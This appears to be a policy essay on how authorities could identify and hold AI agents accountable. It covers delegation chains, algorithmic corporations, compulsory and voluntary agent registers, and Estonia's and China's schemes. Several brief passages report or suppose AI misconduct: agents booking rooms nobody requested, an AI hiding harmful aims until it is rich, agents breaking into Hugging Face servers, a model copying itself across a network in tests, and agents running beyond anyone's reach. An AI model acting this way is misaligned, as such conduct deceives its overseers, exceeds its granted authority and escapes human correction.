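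Within the firm, the authority then has to connect the sub-agents to the agent that started them. The pricing agent gave each one a short summary of its task, and the firm kept no record of which sub-agent received which. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Some of the original context is lost at each step, until the last agent acts with a valid credential that no longer shows for whom it is acting. A signed record of each grant would preserve that information. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes one that travels with the task and lists the whole chain, from the human to the last sub-agent. Each agent can narrow the authority it passes on but can never widen it.

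The authority must also connect the pricing agent's task to one of the 60 hotels. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, which show the user and the agent in separate fields so that a site can distinguish who requested an action from who carried it out. This is harder when several agents form a chain, and in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service in such a chain verify it back to the original human. In September, Surapani and colleagues still found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace, limit and contest an agent's actions from end to end.

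Even with a complete list of names, an investigator could not tell how a request for more revenue led to 65 unwanted reservations. The owner never mentioned reserving rooms, and an ordinary permission to make bookings does not include a purpose. A more precise permission would specify the allowed actions and sites, the time limit and whether the agent could start other agents. Some payment systems already produce records of this kind. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction and returns a receipt. But a room with free cancellation may require no payment when the agent reserves it, so the booking scheme could run for months without creating a payment record.

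The AI company that rents out the model is outside this chain because it gives the sub-agents no permission to book anything, although its servers process their instructions. Its logs may contain those instructions under the pricing firm's key, without showing which hotel or booking they concerned. If the AI company and the pricing firm both stored the same task number, the authority could check one log against the other. If the pricing firm had used models from two AI companies, the authority would need logs from both.

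Even with all these records, the authority would have to decide which of several parties to hold responsible. The owner benefited, the pricing firm configured the agent, and the AI company can plausibly argue that it only supplied a model. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that identity binding can help even when the named party is only partly responsible, since a manager who reviews an agent's work, or the manager's employer, may share the blame. The authority would probably start with the pricing firm, which has the logs and can stop the agent. But perhaps neither the firm nor the owner intended the scheme or could reasonably have foreseen it. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity for such cases.

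### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which humans would own and AIs would run. The argument for it has six premises.

1. The law can treat a changing group as one person. An ordinary company remains the same company after all its staff and shareholders have changed. An A-corp would likewise own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, whichever AIs were running it. Its owners would have to disclose who they were, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on public record.

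2. A digital key can show when the A-corp has acted. The owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which issues limited tokens to other AIs. One sub-agent might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, and another to spend up to $100. Any act with a valid credential counts as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp cannot plead that a sub-agent went beyond its role.

3. The key leads to a human. Owners would stand to lose what they had put into the A-corp. Courts could make them pay more if they had given it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing.

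4. AIs need resources. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs money and above all computing power. The A-corp would hold both, so a fine would make it harder for the AIs that run it to achieve their goals.

5. AI managers will protect those resources. A manager will share wide powers only with AIs that it expects to use them for the same ends. Suppose one agent is to book a flight to Istanbul, and another wants the traveller to go to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi fares to the airport but would not let it spend the travel budget.

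6. Competition will remove the failures. A manager that trusts the wrong AI will lose the A-corp's money, and an A-corp without money cannot buy computing power. Those that survive will behave like single agents with coherent goals.

The first three premises would supply thin identity and the other three thick identity. Officials would not have to settle how many AIs an A-corp contained or what goals each one had. In the hotel case, the same A-corp would have signed all 65 reservations, whichever sub-agents made them. The authority could look up the A-corp's owner, sue the A-corp and leave the AIs to deal with the sub-agent responsible. The technology is ordinary, since websites already prove their identity with similar keys. Arbel and colleagues see no need for a blockchain, because the purpose is to make owners known to the state.

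### How well the premises hold up

One objection to Arbel and colleagues' proposal is that it treats software as though it had feelings. They reply that their argument depends only on behaviour, since an agent that finds its way around obstacles will also adjust to a fine, whether or not it can fear one. Another objection is that AIs would come to control much of the economy. They answer that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and keep them out of critical sectors.

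A third objection is that an AI with harmful goals might behave well until it had gathered enough wealth to pursue them. The authors reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that with an A-corp it would do so in the open, where the state could confiscate them. Other A-corps that profited from an orderly market would also have a reason to stop it. This reply is less reassuring, because an AI that planned to deceive would keep its holdings lawful until confiscation no longer worked.

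The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms. LoPucki thinks they would be useful mostly for crime, and doubts that regulation would work because such businesses could move to the country with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues respond that large countries could enforce their own rules by controlling access to their markets and to computing power.

The premise about resources depends on that control. AIs need computing power, but a fine restrains them only if they cannot get it elsewhere. Some agents run on their users' own computers. Hu and Long (2026) note in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that some services already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer A-corps because contracts with A-corps are enforceable, but a seller who takes payment in advance has little need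 for a contract. Arbel and colleagues also accept that too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily and that the law would eventually have to require them.

The resources also ultimately belong to the human owner. The paper concedes in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take out all the money and close the A-corp, although the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the AIs spend part of the money as they liked. If the hotel owner withdraws the profits every month, the AIs have little to lose and any fine falls mainly on the owner. The A-corp may well work, but only as another form of human liability.

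The evidence that AIs would guard a company's money is thin. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models changed their behaviour as legal penalties changed. A model may well take account of a penalty it has just read about, but that doesn't show that a sub-agent with ten minutes left to run would protect the company's budget for next year.

Competition, for its part, removes A-corps that lose money, and some offences make money. Let g be the gain from the room scheme, p the chance that the authority detects and proves it, F the fine and A the A-corp's assets. Because limited liability caps what the A-corp can pay, the fine deters only if

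p × min(F, A) > g

If the scheme earns €20,000 and the chance of a successful case is 5 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €400,000 to deter it. But an A-corp with only €50,000 has an expected loss of €2,500 however large the fine, so competition will favour the A-corps that cheat. Courts could close the gap by making the owner pay, though this again relies on thin identity. The proposal leaves open the option of unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

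An owner could also spread the work over hundreds of A-corps, each with few assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital, and the nuisance of running so many companies, to discourage this. The deterrent effect would depend on the price, since cheap entries let a few owners register thousands of agents under ERC-8004.

The first three premises are much safer than the other three. Company status, keys and disclosed owners would make agents far easier for an authority to query, even if the AIs never organised themselves in the way the other three premises describe.

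### When the owner is dead, missing or was never there

Suppose the hotel owner dies and nobody tells the pricing firm. The subscription renews automatically, and the agent keeps reserving rooms on the dead owner's behalf. The authority can find the owner's name, but it has nobody to write to until an executor or heir takes charge.

Expiry dates on permissions would limit the damage. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent particular permissions for a fixed period and can end early if the agent misbehaves. A dead owner can neither revoke nor renew a delegation, so monthly permissions would run out within a month. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid,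 so the other 59 hotels could continue to use the pricing agent.

An owner's death would cause fewer problems with an A-corp, because ownership would presumably pass to the heirs like other property, and the authority could sue the A-corp in the meantime.

Some people may want an agent to outlive them. In Hu and Long's speculative design, a person writes instructions while alive, and witnesses later confirm the death. An agent then carries out the instructions indefinitely, spending no more than the return on its own endowment. No relative, court or company could override it, except through a procedure the person had agreed to in advance. So far, participants have only drafted such wills and rehearsed them on a website. Hu and Long ask who would answer for the agent's actions, but leave the question open. Even with perfect thin identity, an authority would have the name of a dead person,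 who could not obey an order.

The authority has similar trouble when it can't find the owner, who may have used a false name from the start. If a company runs the agent, the authority can order that company to stop it, but if the owner ran it on a rented server, the authority has to find the firm that hosts the server. With an A-corp, the authority could seize any assets within its reach without waiting for the owner to appear, though a fraudster would probably leave few behind.

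*Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a way to register agents that have no owner. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal for the body that develops internet standards. Morrison observes that current drafts on agent identity either require a human principal or leave this case undefined. Under the proposal, an agent with no person or organisation at the start of its delegation chain would pay to enter itself in a tamper-evident log. It could then earn money whenever others paid to read its identity record. An auditor could check afterwards that the log had admitted the agent correctly, but a consumer authority would learn only that the fee had come from the holder of some cryptographic key.

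A claim that an agent has no owner is easy to make and hard to check. Somebody wrote the agent's first instructions and paid for its first computing time, and that person may still hold a copy of its key or receive its profits. The authority should look for that person before it accepts the claim, though finding them may not always help. Hu and Long describe Spore.fun, a live experiment in which agents hold their own wallets, pay for their own use of AI models and run where no human can stop them.

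The A-corp does not cover such agents because every A-corp must have an identifiable human owner, even though Arbel and colleagues give dead and unreachable principals as one reason for thick identity. A law could treat whoever launched or last funded an agent as its owner. Without such a law, the authority would have to act through the businesses around the agent. It could ask the travel site to refuse the agent's bookings and the hosting firm, if there is one, to shut the agent down. Neither would need to know whose agent it was.

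## The case for requiring agents to be registered

If the consumer authority cannot find an agent's owner, it could ask a travel site to refuse that agent. A law could go further and require every travel site to refuse any agent without a registered owner, so operators would have to give a name before their agents could trade. Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering agents since her 2024 magazine commentary, *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*.

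### Hadfield's argument

Hadfield's fuller version of 2026 rests on three premises.

1. Courts and regulators can act only against parties that they can identify and reach.
2. Agents act so far from their users' instructions that the people who deal with them cannot tell who is behind them.
3. Private registers bind only their own members.

She concludes that the law has to create a public system of identification and require agents to register in it.

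The premise about courts holds for ordinary lawsuits, in which the defendant's registered address often decides which court can hear the case. But under maritime law, as Cowen and Pearson note in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner is unknown, insolvent or abroad, and pay the claimants from the proceeds. A court might seize an agent's wallet in the same way. However, a ship is valuable and hard to copy, and it has to come into port, whereas an agent may own nothing, and its operator can start a copy elsewhere within minutes. Ships also have to register, and one that sails without a flag risks enforcement action.

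Hadfield borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, to show how independently of its user an agent may act. An agent receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would need to know whom to sue, and the user might never have heard of the supplier.

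Suppliers can protect themselves to some extent, for instance by asking for a name and a bank account before they deliver. Investigators can also manage without a register. In July 2026 agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the trail eventually led to OpenAI. But people harmed by an agent have often had no chance to ask for a name. In the hotel case, the agents dealt with the travel site, never with the travellers who paid the higher prices.

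The premise about private registers is the most open to dispute, because some private systems reach almost everyone. Broughel, in a response to Cowen and Pearson, notes that a handful of companies now handle most email inboxes and that their filters control spam without any public scheme. Hadfield herself has since helped to design a private scheme, which came from a workshop of 25 specialists in August (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). An agent would register with a third-party registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. The registry could trace the identifier to a legal person, as with a number plate. The scheme would need no new legislation or public body.

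The new plan is hard to reconcile with Hadfield's earlier claim that only public registration can govern relations with third parties. Its checks are optional, so an operator who expects trouble can stay out of every registry, and anyone harmed by that operator's agent has no registry to consult. The earlier claim therefore holds for the operators a government would most like to find.

A government can require registration without running the register itself. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could set standards and accredit an independent registry, which it would neither build nor fund. They would keep the registry independent of every company that runs agents, so that officials need not rely on a vendor's claims about its own products.

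The premises also do not show that every agent should register. Hadfield and her co-authors observe that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they would apply the same principle to agents. Arbel and colleagues would require only agents that take economically significant actions to register. That line is difficult to draw because reserving one refundable room costs nothing and harms nobody, but 65 such reservations may drive up prices across a small town.

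### How the businesses that deal with agents would enforce it

Hadfield would leave most of the enforcement to the businesses that deal with agents. In the hotel case it might work as follows.

1. The pricing firm registers its agent. It names the responsible entity, gives an address for legal papers and receives a digital credential tied to the agent's private key.
2. The agent presents the credential when it asks the travel site for a room.
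3. The site checks that the credential is genuine and that the registration is still valid. If not, it refuses the booking.
4. A site that skips the check risks a penalty, as an employer does who fails to check whether a new worker may work in the country.
5. If the authority finds a serious offence, it suspends or revokes the registration. Every site that checks then refuses the agent, which loses most of its commercial value.

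A government that cannot fine a foreign company for failing to register its agents can still fine domestic businesses, such as travel sites, that serve those agents. This would give the company a reason to register them. Hadfield worked out much of this approach for her confidential register of frontier models, where it would give foreign developers the same incentive.

Arbel and colleagues would go further than a fine. A business that failed to check might share liability for what the agent did, and anyone who presented a false credential could face criminal penalties. Cowen and Pearson suggest starting with the companies that sell computing power, since an agent cannot run without it.

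American experience suggests some caution. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging that it had hurt legitimate firms. Broughel thinks the problem was the choice of targets, and would accept such methods if a law openly aimed them at conduct that nobody defends. Such a law would answer the worry about officials' motives, but businesses could still be too cautious. A small hotel that might have to pay for what a stranger's agent does could refuse all agents, including registered ones.

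The scheme also works only if a site can detect that its visitor is an agent. Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on people who buy for themselves, so an agent that uses its owner's browser and bank card could pass for its owner. Cowen and Pearson add that agents could avoid registration by using stolen credentials, privately owned computers or accounts that people open for them. They conclude that registration mainly catches agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Broughel replies that banks' identity checks have the same weakness, and that governments keep those checks because they improve behaviour at the margin.

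After a revocation, an operator may discard the suspended identity and start again with a new one, much as under ERC-8004. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that the holder cannot transfer. This would stop the operator from selling a clean record but not from applying for a second identity, so a suspension has to apply to the responsible entity as well as to the agent's number. It should also be no broader than necessary, because suspending the pricing agent outright would cut off 59 hotels that may have done nothing wrong.

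Blycha and colleagues want governments to require registration before agents become widespread, because registration prevents more harm when it covers a larger share of agents. They cite tests by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a small network in four of five trials, although the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. Nobody would register such copies, so any business that checked registrations would refuse to sell them computing power or buy their work, although the copies could still spread to badly protected machines.

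### What a check on every transaction would take

Checking an agent's registration requires a standard credential that every site can read, a test that the agent holds the matching private key, and current information about suspensions. Much of the technology exists. Drake proposes, in a draft technical standard for an agent identity registry, that competing registrars deal with applicants and a separate operator keep the authoritative record. Agents would prove their identity with a type of access token that web services already use. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity would also need its own physical device, so that nobody could create thousands of identities with software alone.

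The harder choice is how current the information must be. Suppose 2.5 million agents work each day, roughly the number of people who use Muse daily, and each makes 100 requests that require a check. If sites queried the register for every check, it would receive 250 million queries a day, or about 2,900 a second, which a large online service can handle. But the queries would also show the register's operator which agent dealt with which business, and when, which may be far more than a government needs.

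Alternatively, the register could issue signed credentials that expire after an hour, and sites could verify the signatures themselves. If each agent worked for two hours a day, the register would issue 5 million credentials a day, about 58 a second, and would have no record of where agents used them. But a suspended agent could keep trading for up to an hour, and the sub-agents in the hotel case finished within minutes. A sensible compromise might be hourly credentials for small purchases and a live check for large or unusual ones.

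Any register will sometimes fail, and even one that works 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If sites must refuse agents whenever they cannot check them, a failure halts those agents' lawful trade across the country, but if sites may admit unchecked agents, attackers have a reason to bring the register down. Hourly credentials reduce the problem, because agents that already hold one can continue through a short failure. Copies of the register on separate systems would help with longer failures, but would also create more places to attack. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings about the security of Estonia's planned register.

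An entry in the register can also be wrong. An applicant may have used a stolen identity, in which case the authority writes to an innocent person. The owner may have sold the business and told nobody. Or a thief may have used the key of an agent that acted properly. Courts should therefore treat an entry as evidence of who is responsible, and let the named person rebut it. Blycha and colleagues point to land registers, which have rules on when people may rely on an entry, how to correct it and when the registrar is responsible for mistakes.

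Suspending an agent by mistake does more damage than entering a wrong name in the register, because a suspension stops all of the agent's business at once. Except in an emergency, the operator should get notice and a chance to reply before the suspension takes effect. Any appeal should be decided within days.

### Werbach's voluntary tiers

Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes a three-tier register on a blockchain, modelled on company law. The register would offer benefits to attract operators.

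- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration adds a description of the agent and gives the operator legal protections. According to Blycha and colleagues, the entry records the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to meet claims, and a Ricardian contract, a contract that both people and software can read, to govern disputes.

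Limited liability is one incentive to register, as it is for companies, and courts could withdraw it from operators who abused it. The register would also give insurers the information they need to price policies, and Werbach expects registration and insurance to reinforce each other without a government mandate. Presumably businesses would come to prefer insured agents, which would give more operators a reason to register. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company also builds on company law, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends it as a defined target for claims.

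The top tier offers victims compensation and a procedure for getting it, which compulsory registration alone does not. A name and address would be little use to a hotel guest with a €90 claim if a lawsuit cost €2,000. The American Arbitration Association, which has an interest in the matter because it provides dispute resolution, argues that a system that lets agents pay is incomplete without a way to resolve problems afterwards.

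But the incentives are weakest for the operators that governments most need to find. Let q be the yearly chance that a claimant finds the operator and wins, S the amount that limited liability would then save the operator, and c the yearly cost of registration. If other benefits are small, an operator gains from joining when

q × S > c

Suppose that S is €150,000 and c is €1,000. A well-known pricing firm with a 5 per cent chance of losing such a case expects to save €7,500 a year, so it will register. An anonymous reseller with a 0.1 per cent chance expects to save only €150 and will not register, because being hard to find already protects it better than limited liability would.

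Insurance can change this calculation if travel sites require it. But insurers need a record of past losses, and Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent that can discard its history will not bear the consequences of its risky behaviour. If an operator gets limited liability at the standard tier, where no bond is required, victims may also bear losses that the operator would otherwise have had to cover.

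| | Compulsory registration | Werbach's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially high among agents that deal openly with businesses that check | Depends on how much operators value legal protection and insurance |
| Cost | Falls on all operators in scope, on the businesses that check and on the registry | Falls mainly on those who join, and on victims where liability is limited and no bond covers the loss |
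| Who stays out | Agents that pass for people, and those that trade only with businesses that do not check | The same agents, along with anonymous operators and small ones who see no benefit |

For mapping, a compulsory register is clearly better because a voluntary one covers only the operators who chose to join, and officials could not assume that the rest behave like them. Governments could combine the two by requiring basic registration for agents that take consequential actions and leaving the higher tiers voluntary. The compulsory part would then cost little, and a travel site that wanted more assurance could insist on a bond.

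### What an entry must contain

Six fields would be enough for resolution.

| Field | Why an official needs it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier and public key | To match a booking or message to the entry | Everyone |
| Legal name of the responsible entity, with a company or personal number | To know whom to pursue, and to tell apart people with the same name | Everyone for a business; only authorised bodies for a private individual |
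| Address for legal papers within the country | To start a case or send a demand | Everyone, though an individual may use an intermediary's address |
| The company that runs the agent, with an urgent contact | To stop the agent and obtain its log | The company's name for everyone; the urgent contact for authorities |
| Status, with the dates of registration, expiry and any suspension | To know whether the entry was valid when the agent acted | Everyone |
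| Earlier identifiers and earlier responsible entities, with dates | To follow an agent through a sale or a new registration | Authorised bodies |

Sub-agents that run for a few minutes do not need their own entries if their credentials can be traced to their parent's entry and the travel site stores those credentials with the bookings.

Proposals differ most over who can see the name of the person or company behind an agent. Hadfield would make it public. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. Blycha and colleagues would record identities in the register in a form that does not display names.

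A register can protect private individuals' anonymity and still let claimants reach them by publishing an intermediary's address and keeping the individual's name confidential. The claimant sends legal papers to the intermediary, which must forward them or reveal the name to a court. Without that duty, the address would be useless to the claimant. Businesses have a much weaker claim to anonymity because company registers generally publish their names already.

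Other fields help people decide whether to trust an agent. Hadfield and colleagues propose a profile that covers the models an agent uses, the tests it has undergone, what it may do and who authorised it. After finding a faulty agent, an inspector might use the model field to find others with the same fault. But these details change often, and some would help competitors or attackers, so operators should be able to disclose them selectively. If the law let agents own property and be sued in their own names, which Hadfield considers a reasonable possibility, the entry would also have to record their assets or insurance.

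### Whether existing duties are enough

Some scholars think existing law can already do most of what registration would do. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to people under the ordinary rules of agency law, without making the agent a legal person. Desai and Riedl (2026) find that standard software engineering, in which programs send requests to a server that can refuse them, addresses several concerns about agents, arguably better than the law does for human agents.

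Legislation also places duties on companies. Under the EU AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable. American authorities also have laws they can use, and on 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation over safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents.

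OpenAI, however, was a defendant that California could find. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Each fails at some point when nobody can identify a developer or deployer. Kolt adds the concern that even an operator who can be found might escape liability by controlling its agent less, because under agency law liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how far the operator controls it. A register would not fix this, because it records only who is behind an agent, and other laws decide who must pay.

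A register helps most with ordinary firms that would answer a letter if claimants knew where to send it. The pricing firm in the hotel case may well be one of them. The 300 people who complained don't know its name, though the travel site has it from the API key. A register would not find the hidden operator either, since anyone who avoids the courts will avoid the register too, and could only make it harder for that operator's agents to trade.

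A lighter duty than registration could achieve nearly as much for personal agents on a large platform. Meta already has an account for each person who uses Muse, so a government could require Meta to mark the agents' actions, keep a record of which user each agent belongs to, and answer lawful requests. A second register of the same people would add expense and give thieves another target. The case for compulsory registration is stronger for agents that firms run for themselves, on rented servers or with openly available models, because no platform is in a position to take on these duties.

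## The registers that Estonia, China and the United States are planning

Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill that would let people register a code for AI agents acting in their name. China has published a national standard that covers identity codes for agents, and a bill in the US Senate would make companies register before their agents could use large online platforms. Estonian ministers want people to hand routine paperwork to software, Chinese officials want agents from different companies to connect cheaply and securely, and the American bill is meant to stop platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. None of these schemes is designed mainly for investigators, so a consumer authority with 300 hotel complaints would get less help from them than the term "digital IDs" suggests.

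### Estonia's personal code, X-Road and mandates

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. State registers, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file their records under this code, so they can match records about one person without comparing names or dates of birth. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) compares the code to an address. The essay gives the personal view of Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and not official policy.

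The code is not secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves calls it "an address, not a lock". A thief can't log in or sign with the code alone, because both also require an ID card, a phone with Mobile-ID or the Smart-ID app, each with its own keys and PINs.

Each organisation keeps its own database, and X-Road, the national data exchange, connects them. When a pharmacist looks up a prescription, the pharmacy's system sends the customer's personal code over X-Road directly to the health database. The X-Road software at each end verifies the other organisation's identity, encrypts the message and keeps a signed log. X-Road carries several billion queries a year, and Ilves notes that the great majority already pass from one machine to another.

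Estonians also use the code to act for one another. An accountant can log in to the tax board's website under her own code and file returns for a company that has given her the right to do so. A parent can see a child's prescriptions, and a company can let one employee prepare payments that only a board member may approve. Each of these arrangements relies on a mandate, an entry that records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Software can check the mandate without a person reading a letter of authority. The permissions can be very narrow, and Ilves found more than 191 of them for tax and customs reporting alone. Estonia's information system authority, RIA (2026), describes Pääsuke as the central system in which people manage the mandates they have given or received.

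The table shows two invented mandates. The second is of the kind that the new bill should make possible.

| Who grants | Who receives | What it covers | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery, by its company number | Its accountant, by her personal code | Filing VAT returns | 31 December 2027 |
| Mari, by her personal code | Mari's agent code | Paying bills of up to €100 | 30 June 2027 |

Without an agent code, Mari's software cannot be listed in the second column. If she wants it to pay a bill, she has to let it log in as her. The bank then sees only Mari, and the software can do everything she can.

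### From "AI ID codes" to a code for each person

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced Estonia's plan on 17 June 2026, after a meeting of an advisory board on AI. In *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the Estonian government promised "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies and organisations. A user could let an agent only view data, for example, or prepare a payment without sending it. The government also promised that officials and others could verify and audit what the agents did.

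Ilves disputes Bloomberg's report that Estonia would give AI bots legal rights, and the economy ministry took the same position in September. According to Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, an agent would not be a separate person or have rights of its own, and everything it did would be tied to the human who put it to use.

In August, Ilves described the design then under discussion. The agent code would have the same format as a personal code but would begin with a 9. The first digit of an ordinary code shows its holder's sex and century of birth, and no living person's code starts with 9, so a clerk or a computer could immediately recognize the user as a machine. A separate register would link the code to its owner. A person would have one extra identity for all their software to use, rather than a code for each agent, because, Ilves explained, someone might run dozens of agents in dozens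 of versions in a single day.

The ministry filled in more of the plan in September. Registration would be voluntary, and open to Estonian citizens, to foreigners with a right to live in the country and to e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity but usually no home there. Websites and banks could decide whether to admit agents and on what terms. Tähismaa lists three uses for the first trials:

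- summarising ten years of a person's blood tests from the health insurance fund's data
- filing VAT and payroll tax returns
- paying bills from a bank account within set limits.

The minister for economy and industry, Liina Vahtras, gave the example of an agent that could pay bills of up to €100 by itself but would need its owner's approval for larger ones.

At that point the plan still allowed a person to have several agents for different purposes. By late October the government had narrowed it. At first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and companies, which Michal had included in June, will not. Daily Baltic reported that the government would see how this worked before deciding on anything further.

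The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. Teige (2026) reported the next day, in *Estonia's Code for AI*, that it amends the Public Information Act. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), the bill's stated aim is to make clear whether a person or that person's agent has acted, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. The bill becomes law only if the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes it in three readings. The ministry intended to begin preparing the service and the trials after the plan was approved, so agent codes will probably not be available for some time.

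### Cybernetica's objections and the minister's reply

Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. According to Daily Baltic, the deadline passed without a single ministry giving its approval, and only the State Chancellery backed the draft.

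Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Ansper warned that if the agent's protection were weaker and people gave it broad powers, the whole system could become less secure. Cybernetica developed technology used in Smart-ID, so it might profit from a stricter requirement, but the argument follows from how the personal code works. If that code identifies a person without proving who is using it, an agent's code would have the same limitation.

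Suppose a payment request reaches Mari's bank with her agent's code. The bank can look up the code, find Mari and see that the agent may pay bills of up to €100. It still cannot tell whether the request came from her agent or from a thief who read the code on an invoice. To prove that it sent the request, the agent needs a private key, which must be stored where the software can use it without Mari, perhaps on a rented server. A thief who copied the key could do anything she had authorized the agent to do. If the €100 limit applied to each payment but not to the total, the thief could take €5,000 in 50 payments.

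Software also can't sign a tax return the way Mari can, because under EU law only a natural person can create an electronic signature. Either she signs it herself, which defeats some of the purpose of using an agent, or the tax board accepts weaker proof from the agent.

Vahtras replied that the codes would help people to distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents their own identities. This addresses the newspaper reports about legal rights for bots, but not Ansper's objection. A code that only labels a visitor as software is less dangerous than one that opens bank accounts, and might be useful to a website. But each of the three trials involves medical records, taxes or money, and the organisation at the other end has to know that the agent is genuine.

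RIA is addressing some of this in its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project, which has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Its staff will work out how a public service can check whom an agent represents, what it may do and under what authority it acted. They treat reading, acting and signing as separate matters, so permission to read does not become permission to act. They will also test a service from start to finish. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians could have agent codes well before public services have common rules for checking them. The limit of one code per person and the banks' right to set their own limits reduce this risk, but Ansper is right that controls should be in place before agents get broad powers.

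### What an Estonian authority could find out

The Estonian design is, in principle, excellent for queries. An authority that has an agent code can look up the agent's owner in the register, then use the owner's personal code to find their address in the population register. It would not need to trace a wallet or ask a company. E-residents would be harder to reach because, although Estonia has checked their names and documents, they may live on another continent.

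The authority might not learn which agent had acted. If Mari uses the same code for her tax software and her travel assistant, the authority can tell only that some of her software made a booking. The September plan, with several agents per person, would have let officials tell the two apart. This distinction matters more to an inspector looking for a fault in one product than to a bank, which wants to know whom to charge.

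An audit would be laborious because the records of what the agent did would remain with the tax board, the bank and whoever else had dealt with it. The code would identify only a person and a mandate. Once an official had a legal right to each set of records, the shared code would make them much easier to join. It would also make a detailed picture of someone's life easier to assemble, though Estonians can already see who has looked up some of their data.

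The scheme would help least with mapping because it is voluntary, excludes companies and allows each person at most one code. If 100,000 people registered and each ran five agents under their code, the register would have 100,000 entries for 500,000 agents, and officials could not infer how many agents were operating without a code.

In the hotel case, the authority would probably find nothing. The pricing firm is a company, so it could not register at first. The hotel owner could register as an individual but would have no reason to lend a personal agent code to a firm that works for 59 other hotels. No rule would require the travel site to ask for a code.

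### China's standard for connecting agents

On 26 June 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation released "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", the country's first national standard on how agents connect. Its seven parts begin with the overall architecture and include one on setting up identity codes and another on how agents use tools. The state broadcaster CCTV described a "closed-loop system" with a single framework for managing the identity of all AI agents, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*.

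The standard covers cases such as a factory's purchasing agent ordering parts from a supplier's sales agent. The two companies may have built their agents on different software. Without a common standard, their engineers have to agree on how each agent will find the other, identify itself, exchange messages and gain access to the other company's systems. A common standard lets a company buy components that already work together, which CCTV said would cut development costs and bring products to market sooner.

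The standard is probably voluntary. Chinese law reserves mandatory national standards mainly for matters such as health, safety and national security, and lets companies choose whether to follow the rest. Cao calls this one a guideline and describes benefits for companies that use it but no penalty for those that do not. CCTV, however, spoke of all AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary standard. Companies may still adopt a voluntary standard quickly if a ministry refers to it in a regulation or state-owned companies demand it from their suppliers.

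Who issues the codes and who can look them up matters more to an official, but CCTV's account, as Cao relays it, does not settle either question. A standard for writing codes does not by itself create a register of them, just as a vehicle identification number does not by itself identify a car's owner. If Chinese companies issue their own codes, an official who finds one may have to ask the company whose agent it is. If a central body issues the codes and records who holds them, officials could look up an agent's holder as easily as a car's owner.

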